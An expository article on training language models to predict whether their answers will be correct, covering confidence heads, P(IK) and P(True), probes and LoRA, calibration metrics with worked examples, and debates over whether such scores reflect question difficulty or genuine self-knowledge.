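# Training language models to predict whether they will be correct

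## What is being predicted, and the question about it

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a question, it nearly always produces an answer, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers therefore train models to also output the probability that an answer is correct, or that it will be. Software built around a model can use this probability to decide whether to look something up, hand the question to a stronger model, or decline to answer. A correctness predictor is any trained system that supplies this probability, whether or not it is part of the model that answers.

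Much of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They found that models can learn to predict well whether they will be correct on the kind of question they train on. It is less clear whether a predictor does well because it picks up something about the particular model or only because it can tell hard questions from easy ones.

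### One question, three numbers

Many of these studies use TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. One question is "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?", and the expected answer is *Sunset Boulevard*. A confidence estimate can come from three sources.

One is a confidence head. As the model processes the question, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The model's ordinary output layer converts the last of these lists into probabilities for the next token. A confidence head is a second, much smaller output layer that converts activations into a single number between 0 and 1. In its simplest form it computes

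$$\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b),$$

where **h** is the list of activations at the final token, **w** and *b* are weights that training sets, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The head can do this before the model has answered at all.

In another method, the model answers first. The researchers then show it the question and the proposed answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability the model gives to "(A)" is called P(True). It needs no extra layer because it is an ordinary next-token probability. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that divides the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a confidence of 0.75.

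The model can also write "Confidence: 90%", and a program reads the number out of the text. Stated confidence works even with commercial models that expose only their text, but it is coarse. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026), a survey of the field, reports one finding that over 75% of confidence ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three values.

All of these can be collected for the same question without any training. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 100 TriviaQA questions. Each model gave an answer with a stated confidence, then a P(True) for that answer, and then answered three more times so that the experimenters could count how often it repeated itself. A predictor trained on automatic grades learns partly from grading mistakes. In this experiment,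 string matching put the two models' accuracy at 0.86 and 0.88. A manual check of the supposed errors restored seven correct answers and removed a disputed question about the origin of French fries, which raised the figures to 0.909 and 0.919.

### Probes, fine-tuning and LoRA

A probe can have exactly the same form as the head above. It is a probe because researchers freeze the model and train only the small classifier. If a probe succeeds, the information was already present in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that the model may not use the information a probe finds.

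Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on new examples, which here are questions paired with grades of the model's own answers. Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so most recent work uses low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, and only those two are trained. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the inner dimension of 8 that Kapoor and colleagues used, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

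Fine-tuning complicates claims of self-knowledge, because the network that makes the predictions may not be the one whose accuracy is predicted. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained LoRA adapters only to predict accuracy, and the adapted networks could no longer answer questions. These networks predicted the accuracy of the original, unadapted model, so that is what "its own accuracy" means in such a study.

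### Before the answer and after it

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the predicted chance that the model will answer correctly, judged from the question alone. The quantity it aims at is a success rate. Let the model answer the Lloyd Webber question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and suppose that 20 answers are right. The ideal P(IK) is then 0.67. But no single answer is two-thirds right: the ideal P(True) is 1 for each of the 20 correct answers and 0 for each of the other 10. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two quantities as

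$$P(c=1\mid x)\quad\text{and}\quad P(c=1\mid x,z,\hat y),$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer, *x* is the question, *z* is any reasoning the model wrote down, and *ŷ* is its answer.

The word "know" in P(IK) is too strong. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with a counterexample in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks integers at random will be right about three times in four, so it should get a P(IK) of 0.75 even though it knows nothing about composite numbers.

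A different difficulty with P(True) is that a model can do the task by checking the proposed answer. One example in the Anthropic study proposes 28,347 as the value of 33 × 849. The product is 28,017, and anyone who multiplies can reject the proposal without knowing anything about the model that made it. So Kadavath and colleagues class P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as a question about the model. They add that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell words it wrote from words someone else supplied. The judgement before the answer is therefore the cleaner test of self-knowledge, which is why Yax and colleagues chose it.

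A model can usually judge its answer better after giving it than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compares the confidence that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models stated before and after answering. The later judgement separated right from wrong answers better in nearly all settings, mostly by a modest margin. The big gain was for the two commercial models in mathematics, where their AUROC (a measure of ranking, defined below) rose from 0.61 to 0.77. The open models' AUROC in mathematics rose only from 0.59 to 0.62. On logic questions, the commercial models did better before answering.

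The two judgements are not always distinct. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found that when models trained to reason step by step were asked whether they could solve a mathematics problem, they often tried to solve it before replying. In those cases the model makes its judgement before giving its official answer, but after working on the problem.

### Measuring how good the number is

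Suppose a model answers four questions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and gets the first two right and the last two wrong.

AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank the answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5. There are four such pairs here (0.9 and 0.8, each against 0.6 and 0.3), and the correct answer has the higher confidence in all four, so the AUROC is 1.0.

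The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better:

$$\frac{0.1^2+0.2^2+0.6^2+0.3^2}{4}=\frac{0.01+0.04+0.36+0.09}{4}=0.125.$$

So the ranking is perfect, but the probabilities still incur a loss, mostly from the 0.6 assigned to a wrong answer. A Brier score above zero does not by itself mean that the confidences are miscalibrated. A forecaster who assigns 0.7 to answers that are right 70% of the time still has an average score of 0.21.

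This last forecaster is calibrated, meaning that of the answers it gives a 70% chance of being right, 70% are right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into groups, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If the four answers are split into two pairs, the upper pair has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 1, the lower pair has an average confidence of 0.45 and an accuracy of 0, and the ECE is 0.30. If all four are in a single group, the ECE is 0.15. The result depends on the grouping, and four answers are far too few to establish calibration. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of predictions in each.

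A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If all four answers get a confidence of 0.5, which is the model's actual accuracy, the ECE is a perfect 0, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 and the Brier score doubles to 0.25. Finlay and colleagues warn about this case and report all three measures. According to Liu and colleagues, AUROC mixes the quality of the confidence with how good the model is at the underlying task, which makes it awkward to compare a strong model with a weak one. Papers also differ in what they mean by "calibration", which Moran and Whiting use for the ability to rank.

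### What a good score could reflect

None of these measures shows where a good score comes from. Kadavath and colleagues raised this problem in a footnote to their claim that P(IK) is about the model. They wrote that the model could instead be learning "how hard is this question in general?", and they partly addressed this concern by comparing two models with different training data. Later work makes it useful to distinguish three explanations for a good score: (a) shared difficulty, (b) the model's track record on similar questions, and (c) a present state of the model.

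Shared difficulty is whatever makes a question hard for language models in general. The exact date of a musical's premiere is harder than the name of the first US president, and a predictor can learn to recognize obscure names, precise dates or long chains of arithmetic without any access to the model in question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of similar size and found that, on average, any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Knowing only whether one model answered a factual question correctly would therefore be enough to predict another model's result about 80% of the time.

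A model's track record is specific to that model, but predicting from it does not require introspection. If a model keeps failing questions on ophthalmology, its predictor learns from the graded examples to give the next ophthalmology question a low score. Yax and colleagues call this a third-person form of self-assessment, because an outside observer with the same examples could learn the same thing.

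A present state is something that happens in the model as it processes a particular question. It might be whether the model has retrieved a relevant memory, an example from Ashuach and colleagues, or how settled the answer is. Yax and colleagues measure output consistency on a scale from 0, for an even spread of probability, to 1, for total concentration. A model that puts 97% of its probability on one of four options and 1% on each of the others scores about 0.88, whether the favoured option is right or wrong.

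A score can depend on the model's present state without involving anything like introspection. For example, a predictor could rely only on whether a name is familiar to the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the mechanism for recognizing a familiar name appears to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about whoever or whatever has that name.

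The three explanations lead to different expectations, and most experiments in this field in effect test them. Suppose a predictor trained on trivia is tested on law. If it learned shared difficulty, it should keep some of its skill, to the extent that hard questions look alike in both fields. If it learned a track record, that record should be nearly useless for law; Yax and colleagues compare this to guessing a person's taste in food from their taste in films. If it relies on settledness, which exists for any question, it should still rank answers sensibly, but its calibration may suffer because the accuracy that goes with a given degree of settledness may change. Success on new topics is therefore good evidence against a pure track record, but it does much less to distinguish shared difficulty from a present state.

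Other models' errors are better suited to showing what a correctness score reflects. A score that reflects shared difficulty should predict another model's mistakes about as well as the model's own. A score based on a track record should fit the model whose answers were graded, but a different network trained on the same grades should predict that model's errors equally well. Only a score that reflects the model's present state should give its own activations an advantage over every outsider. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) follows this reasoning and takes the absence of such an advantage as a sign that models have little private knowledge of their own correctness. Ashuach and colleagues object that when models agree on most questions, the average could hide a real advantage, so they look for it in the questions on which two models disagree.

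Models make some errors with confidence, meaning they would give the same wrong answer nearly every time they were asked. A predictor that relies on how settled the model's answer is will give these errors a high score, so the explanation closest to self-knowledge predicts the worst performance on them. A predictor that relies on shared difficulty can flag such an error if the question looks like one that models tend to miss, and one that relies on the model's track record can flag it if the topic is a known weak spot. Whether a predictor catches confident errors therefore doesn't prove whether it has access to the model's own state.

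That last prediction holds for settledness, but perhaps not for every internal state. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, borrow a distinction from neuroscience. On a first-order account, confidence is a readout of the same signal that produced the answer, so it cannot reveal that the answer was a mistake. On a second-order account, a partly separate computation evaluates the answer and could reveal a mistake. In experiments mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B, they found that stated confidence draws on a representation that forms just after the answer and carries more information than the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which favours the second-order account. But the extra information is not necessarily about whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that a model's stated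 confidence is more closely related to whether the model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right.

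## What the training objective can and cannot teach

Training fits a correctness predictor's probabilities to a set of graded answers, usually by minimizing the Brier score or cross-entropy. If the predicted probability of being correct is *p*, the cross-entropy loss is −log *p* when the answer is right and −log(1 − *p*) when it is wrong. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true probability. This guarantee is limited because the true probability depends on the information available to the predictor.

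### What the loss rewards

Take all the questions that look the same to a predictor, and suppose that the model gets a share *q* of them right. The predictor has to give them all the same number, *p*. Its expected Brier score on them is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on *p*, and the squared term is zero only when *p* = *q*. Under cross-entropy the expected loss is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which also has its minimum at *p* = *q*. So the best output is the frequency of correct answers among questions that share the features the predictor uses. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) proves more generally that the probability conditional on whatever information a predictor uses minimises the expected Brier score. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to confidence that a model states in words. Its loss is lowest when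 the model puts all its probability on the percentage nearest to the true one, for example 67% for a true probability of 0.667.

The loss favours more informative features, but it does not depend on where the information comes from, so it does not determine which features the predictor uses. A predictor that sees only the topic of a question can be perfectly calibrated, and so can one that reads the model's activations.

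Tasche also splits the Brier score into parts. Let *p* be the predictor's output, *q* the probability of a correct answer given the information the predictor uses, and *r* the probability given all the information available. Then

$$\text{Brier}=E[r(1-r)]+E[(r-q)^2]+E[(q-p)^2].$$

The first part is uncertainty that nobody can remove, the second is the grouping loss, which comes from treating different cases as if they were alike, and the third is miscalibration. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates the grouping loss with a calibrated classifier that assigns each person in a group a 0.6 probability of having cancer. Exactly 60% of them have it, but the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same analysis to language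 models, whose confidence can be calibrated overall and still be far off for certain types of question.

### A hundred questions and two models

If models A and B answer the same questions, a predictor that uses only shared difficulty can identify the questions both get right and those both get wrong, but it cannot predict which model will succeed on the rest.

| Outcome | Questions | Predictor's score |
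|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Only A right | 10 | 0.5 |
| Only B right | 10 | 0.5 |

Model A gets 60 of 100 questions right. The predictor makes no error on the first 80 questions and a squared error of 0.25 on each of the other 20, so its Brier score for A is 20 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.05. A forecaster who always predicts 60% scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The AUROC compares each of A's 60 right answers with each of its 40 wrong ones, which gives 2,400 pairs. The 50 right answers with a score of 1 score higher than all 40 wrong answers, which accounts for 2,000 pairs. The 10 right answers with a score of 0.5 score higher than the 30 wrong answers at 0, which adds another 300. The remaining 100 pairs are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 2,350 / 2,400, or about 0.98. A is also perfectly calibrated, since it is right on all the questions scored 1, half of those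 scored 0.5 and none of those scored 0.

On the 20 disputed questions, however, every score is 0.5, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. The predictor has no model-specific information. The same scores predict B's correctness exactly as well as A's.

Suppose a second predictor has a signal about A that is correct on 70% of the disputed questions, and it outputs 0.7 or 0.3 accordingly. Its AUROC on those questions is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the first predictor. Over all 100 questions, the AUROC rises only from 0.979 to 0.988, and the Brier score falls from 0.050 to 0.042. Differences this small can easily be hidden by noise in an ordinary test set. Real predictors estimate shared difficulty imperfectly and score well below 0.98, but the disputed questions would still have little weight in the total. Good overall scores therefore cannot show whether a predictor has any information about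 the model in particular.

The Brier score of 0.05 also doesn't show how much a better-informed predictor could improve on it. If A always gives the same answer to the same question, the whole score is grouping loss, which such a predictor could remove. If A in effect tosses a coin on those 20 questions, the whole score is irreducible. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out more generally that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 may have the best possible probabilities or poor ones.

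Restricting the test to disputed questions, which only one of models A and B gets right, can make information about B misleading for predicting A's correctness. Suppose an outsider has no information about difficulty but can identify exactly which questions B gets right. When B is right, A is right on 50 of 60 questions, so the outsider predicts 0.83. When B is wrong, A is right on 10 of 40, so it predicts 0.25. Its AUROC for A is 0.79 over all the questions but 0 on the disputed ones, because there it gives the higher score to every question A misses and the lower score to every question A gets right. Ashuach and colleagues describe activations as a mixture of a public part, which any model could derive from the question, and a private part specific to the model that processes it. An outside model's private part can help predict whether A is right when the two models agree, but it misleads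 when they disagree.

A model's own state is also hard to separate from the difficulty a problem has for models in general. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that gets it wrong. (With A and B as the group, the predictor in the table outputs one minus this difficulty.) The researchers compared eight models on competition mathematics. They also reworded problems without changing the meaning and measured how unstable some of the models' answers were. Qwen3-8B answered one problem correctly, but across seven rewordings it gave the right option twice, the same wrong option three times and no usable answer twice. Three quarters of the reference models got that problem wrong.

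In general, one model's instability had a rank correlation of about 0.55 with how hard the problem was for the other models, and the correlation was still 0.49 among problems that the model itself had answered correctly. A predictor that used A's present state would therefore also predict many of B's errors, so success in predicting B is poor evidence that a predictor does not use A's state.

### Correctness is a function of the question

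No choice of metric removes a deeper difficulty, which is that an outsider with enough graded examples could in principle learn to predict whether a model will be correct without seeing its activations. If the model always picks the most probable next token, it always gives the same answer to the same question, so the text of the question alone determines whether that answer is right. With random sampling, the question instead determines how often the model is right, and the outsider could learn that too.

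For a fixed model, the activations hold no more information about whether its answer will be correct than the input does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses the same theorem to prove that the internal representations of the language model BERT hold no more information about the grammatical properties of words than the sentence itself does.

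Collecting "enough graded examples" may be impossible. An outsider could also predict the model's answers perfectly by running a copy of it. So the argument doesn't show that the model lacks self-knowledge, but it does mean that a claim of self-knowledge has to be about how the prediction is computed, how few examples are needed to learn it, or how well it carries over to topics outside the training set.

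In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection if it yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. By this definition, someone who wakes up and correctly reports a fever by reading the thermometer an experimenter used on them is not introspecting, because anyone else could read it too.

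Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Models told to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always said high, whatever the setting, and they judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text. The definition of introspection used here limits how much computation an outside predictor may use. If an outsider needs a much larger network to predict a model's correctness as well as the model itself does, that result would not refute a claim of introspection.

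Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard. Their first condition, privileged access, requires a report to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot reproduce. Taken literally, this rules out every correctness score from an unaltered, deterministic model, because the input fixes all of the model's internal states. For such a model, the condition makes sense only relative to an outsider with limited means, which is how they apply it. They revisited an earlier experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B learned, from examples in its prompt, to predict labels computed from its own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token before the model processes it) predicted the labels as well as the model did, or better. The literal reading does work for experiments in which researchers alter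 activations directly, because the input then no longer determines the internal states.

Their second condition is that the report must come from a representation *about* the model's other representations. Accuracy can't establish this. A rule that flags tampering whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be highly reliable without any self-monitoring. The same is true of a confidence head that measures only how settled an answer is, though a user who just wants to know when to distrust an answer may not care.

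The number of examples is easier to measure. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) replaces the usual notion of information with one that depends on a limited supply of training data. Under this definition, processing can increase information by making it easier to extract. A model's activations could then contain more information than the question text, even though the text determines them. One could test this by comparing how quickly a probe on the model's activations and an outsider learn from the same grades.

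*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) offers a complementary method that measures what a representation adds to a baseline, instead of comparing how well each does alone. To apply it to correctness, researchers would give a predictor everything the outsider has, then add the model's own activations and check whether the prediction improves. This seems to suit the question better than comparing two separate predictors, which can perform equally well even if each has information the other lacks.

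### Settings the model cannot see

*Generalized Correctness Models* argues in an appendix that self-knowledge of correctness is implausible for a different reason. A model's results depend on settings it plausibly has no information about, such as temperature and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory). Results also depend on whether the model reasoned before answering, but chat software often deletes earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the model has no record of whether it reasoned before an earlier answer.

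The researchers changed each setting and counted how many of the model's answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Raising the temperature of Qwen2.5-7B from 0 to 0.7 changed the result on 8.7% of questions. Switching reasoning on or off in Qwen3-8B changed 15.2%, and quantizing Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits changed 20.0%. Overall accuracy moved by at most three percentage points, so the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

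The figures do not support so strong a conclusion. Suppose a model knew exactly which questions it gets right under one setting and wrongly assumed that this setting still applied. It would predict its own results correctly 91% of the time after the temperature change, 85% after the change in reasoning and 80% after quantization. In the same study, predictors that saw only the question were at most about 74%, 77% and 72% accurate for these three models. A model could therefore predict its own results much better than anything the study found, even without knowing its settings. Some of the change at temperature 0.7 must also be sampling noise, which knowing the temperature would not help to predict.

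The argument also applies only to self-knowledge that relies on a memory of past performance. A head that reads the model's current activations needs no separate information about quantization, because the quantized weights produce those activations. Testing would have to show whether a head trained before quantization could still use them correctly. Temperature is harder for such a head to account for, since it affects only the choice of each token and leaves the activations for the question unchanged.

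The researchers contrast the supposed weakness of self-knowledge with their outside predictor, which still performed well under settings absent from its training. Its AUROC was 0.897 for the quantized Llama model, against 0.890 for the original. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.872 to 0.827 when the model reasoned. But this predictor had no information about the settings either, so good predictions evidently don't require it. The predictor also had access to the answers and could check them.

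### What the label allows

The labels used in training also limit what a model can learn. Suppose a model always gets one ophthalmology question right and always gets another wrong, and the training data labels both with the model's average on the topic, 0.5. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for both has the lowest loss, while one that correctly outputs 1 and 0 incurs a loss of 0.25 on each. With such labels, the model can learn only how hard each type of question is, and it is penalized for distinguishing between questions of the same type. An early study of stated confidence used group averages as labels. Li and colleagues object that using them means assuming all questions in a group are equivalent.

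The label determines the ideal output, but not how a predictor estimates the average for each type of question. If a model's answers are less settled on hard types, a predictor can use settledness as a stand-in for type, and it may then give different scores to questions of the same type. Imperfect training can therefore produce scores that are more useful than the ideal output.

Grading one answer per question avoids the averaging but adds noise. For the Lloyd Webber question, which the model gets right two times out of three, a single grade is 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.47 around the true rate. The average of 30 grades has a standard deviation of 0.09. Both kinds of label have the same expected value, so a predictor would learn the same thing from either with unlimited data. With limited data, a predictor trained on single grades must average out the noise across similar questions,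 which favours broad features such as topic. Repeated sampling measures each question's success rate almost directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues list having several labels per item among the special settings where estimating true probabilities is feasible. Li and colleagues train on single grades instead, citing the computation that repeated sampling requires.

Some methods sample many answers to each question and use the agreement among them as the label, without grading them. If the model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, the label is 1, so the loss trains the model to predict how consistent its answers are.

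If the label for each of the 100 questions were the mean of A's and B's grades, all 20 disputed questions would have a label of 0.5. The predictor in the table would then be the best possible, and full access to A's activations would not improve it.

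## Training a head to predict correctness

The original method for P(IK), from 2022, samples many answers to each question and then fine-tunes a whole language model along with a small head. Later methods need fewer graded answers and train fewer weights, often leaving the language model itself unchanged. They also differ in whether the same network answers the question and predicts correctness, which affects whether a score can reflect the answering model's internal states.

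### The P(IK) recipe

Kadavath and colleagues began with an ordinary pretrained model. They prompted it with each TriviaQA question, preceded by ten other questions and their answers to keep it to the expected format. For each question, they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1, which means the model generates each token with the probability it assigns to that token. A program graded the answers by comparing strings.

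If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the researchers put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 copies labelled "I don't know" into the training set. The cross-entropy over all 30 copies is lowest when the head outputs 2/3, the fraction of answers that were right. But each copy pushes the output towards 0 or 1, and the researchers found that they needed unusually large batches to average out this noise. A training step used 7,680 copies, equivalent to 30 copies each of 256 questions.

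The head produces a number at every token, but the loss used only the number at the last token of the question. Training adjusted all the model's weights as well as the head's.

The researchers also tried having the model write its confidence. They asked "With what confidence could you answer this question?", with answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and hoped that a few examples in the prompt would help the model with unfamiliar kinds of questions. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they continued with the head, which has the advantage of giving a score at any point in a text. Yax and colleagues overstate this result when they cite the study as having shown that a head works better than training a model to write its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues report only the lack of major gains, and they thought the written version worth another try.

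Another option was to measure how much a model's answers vary, which requires no training. Kadavath and colleagues estimated this from 200 answers per question, and it helped separate questions the model got right from those it got wrong. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it worked less well for larger models, because they often wrote many different correct programs for the same problem.

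On TriviaQA questions that were not in the training data, the head of the largest model (52 billion parameters) reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. Always predicting 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25. The researchers also trained a head on four tasks at once. On new questions from the same tasks, its AUROC was 0.873 for trivia, 0.881 for writing Python functions, 0.987 for arithmetic and 0.853 for LAMBADA, where the model predicts the missing last word of a passage.

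These tests were harsher than the training objective because the researchers rounded each success rate to 1 if it was above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. A question with 16 right answers out of 30 counted as known, and one with 15 counted as unknown. If a head outputs 0.67 for a question with 20 right answers, it does exactly what it was trained to do, but the question still adds a squared error of 0.11. Some of the 0.151 therefore comes from the rounding.

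The study compared models from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the larger models' heads were very well calibrated, and the smallest models had the largest calibration errors. AUROC also rose with size on tasks outside the training data. For ranking trivia questions, size may matter little beyond some point. Two 12B models with heads trained on their own graded answers reached AUROCs of 0.863 and 0.872, about the same as the 52B model. The researchers had pretrained these two models on different data for another experiment.

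### One grade per answer

Sampling 30 answers to every question takes a lot of compute. Kapoor and colleagues instead generated one answer per question, always choosing the most probable next token, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade answers to open-ended questions. Their predictors take both the question and the answer as input, so they estimate whether a particular answer is right, as P(True) does.

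They compared three designs:

- **Probe:** a small neural network reads the last layer's activations, and the language model stays frozen.
- **LoRA:** the same small network, but training also adds low-rank adapters to the language model and so can change its activations.
- **LoRA + Prompt:** there is no extra output layer. The text asks whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes, and training adjusts the adapters so that the model gives the right token a high probability.

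The training set had about 20,000 graded answers from 16 collections of questions, mostly on science, common sense and reading comprehension. The researchers used another 2,000 answers to rescale the finished scores. The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. They were tested on MMLU, which was not among the 16 collections, both in its usual multiple-choice form and without the answer options.

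The grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo, made mistakes. On five MMLU subjects, its estimate of a model's accuracy differed from human graders' by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by 14.8 points in both anatomy and elementary mathematics. Checking whether the response contained the reference answer was worse, with an average difference of 16.8 points. GPT-4 was off by 4.5 points, but the researchers chose GPT-3.5 Turbo to save time and money.

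Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat both the untrained true-or-false prompt and a method that samples ten answers and measures their agreement. More data kept helping, though less so after about 5,000 answers. These results used one grade per question, which tends to make the head rely on broad features such as topic when data is limited.

The frozen probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions but fell short on open-ended ones, where LoRA with the prompt did best. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that good estimates require changing the model's features. A frozen probe can only use information that is already easy to extract from the last layer, while adapters can let the network compute something new about the answer, such as whether it fits the question.

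To counter the harm from changing the network, the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the original model's word probabilities. The penalty made the predicted probabilities of correctness much more accurate, cutting the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, but it hardly improved the ranking, raising the AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which compares each with their average. The results table labels the penalty "KL", for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common related measure that the researchers tried in both directions and found inadequate.

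They also tested whether people use such scores. They recruited 181 participants online to answer multiple-choice questions. Most participants saw an answer from Mistral 7B Instruct before choosing their own, and some versions of the study also showed a confidence score. About 20 people saw each version. Participants followed the model more often when a trained score was high and less often when it was low, and they largely ignored scores that were random numbers. The scores mainly helped the weakest participants and did little for average accuracy. Participants also learned after every question whether they had been right, so they could judge the model's reliability without a score. The researchers call the study preliminary, and groups of 20 are too small to support much more than the finding that people respond to informative scores.

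The claim that models *must* be taught has held up less well than the methods. It was based on results from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote their confidence next to their answers. Without any training, their scores had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, respectively. These figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight mistakes for the scores to distinguish from correct answers, but they are far above what Kapoor and colleagues got from prompting. Training still makes a large difference for small open models.

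### Heads on frozen models

Several newer methods leave the language model unchanged. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a very simple probe. They ran six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on TriviaQA questions and saved the activations at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer. They then had the model answer at temperature 0 and graded the result.

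The probe needs only two averages: the mean activations for questions the model got right, **μ**₁, and for those it got wrong, **μ**₀. The difference between them gives a direction, and a new question's score is its position along that direction:

$$\mathbf{w}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_1-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0,\qquad \text{score}(\mathbf{h})=\frac{(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert},$$

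where **h** is the list of activations for the new question and **μ** is the midpoint between the two averages. The score is not a probability, so the researchers evaluated it only by AUROC. They used 10,000 separate questions to choose the layer to read. Early layers worked poorly, and the best one usually lay between the middle of the network and the end.

On new TriviaQA questions, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 when the same models were asked for a percentage. The probe worked fairly well with as few as 160 graded questions, and 2,560 were as good as the full set of 48,540. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the small number of examples needed as evidence that the models represent their chance of success along a single direction. But the probe computes only two averages, so it has little to fit and would need few examples for many other features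 too, such as a question's topic. On TriviaQA, a classifier that used only a text embedding of the question did slightly better than the probe for five of the six models.

Some of the models occasionally wrote "I don't know". The researchers graded this as wrong, and these questions had the lowest scores. Part of the AUROC for these models therefore comes from predicting when they will decline to answer, which is easier to connect with an internal state than a mistake is. Some mistakes also had high scores. When the researchers asked Mistral 7B for birth years, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein got very high scores and correct answers. A. A. Milne also got a very high score, but the model answered 1892 instead of 1882. A probe that measures how familiar a name is would produce this pattern.

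Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, can be probed at more points. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split these chains wherever the model started on a new approach, which they recognized by words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the intermediate answer from each piece and graded it. The probe, a network with at most two layers, took as input the final-layer activations at the end of the piece. Each dataset's training set had at most 1,000 examples, and a linear probe was often enough.

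For an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on text that the larger R1 wrote), the AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, which consists of competition problems, but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues describe the ECE as below 0.1, which is true of most of their probes, but it reaches 0.14 on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. When they stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe's score was high enough, the model used up to 24% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. So the activations contained information about correctness that the model was not using to stop sooner.

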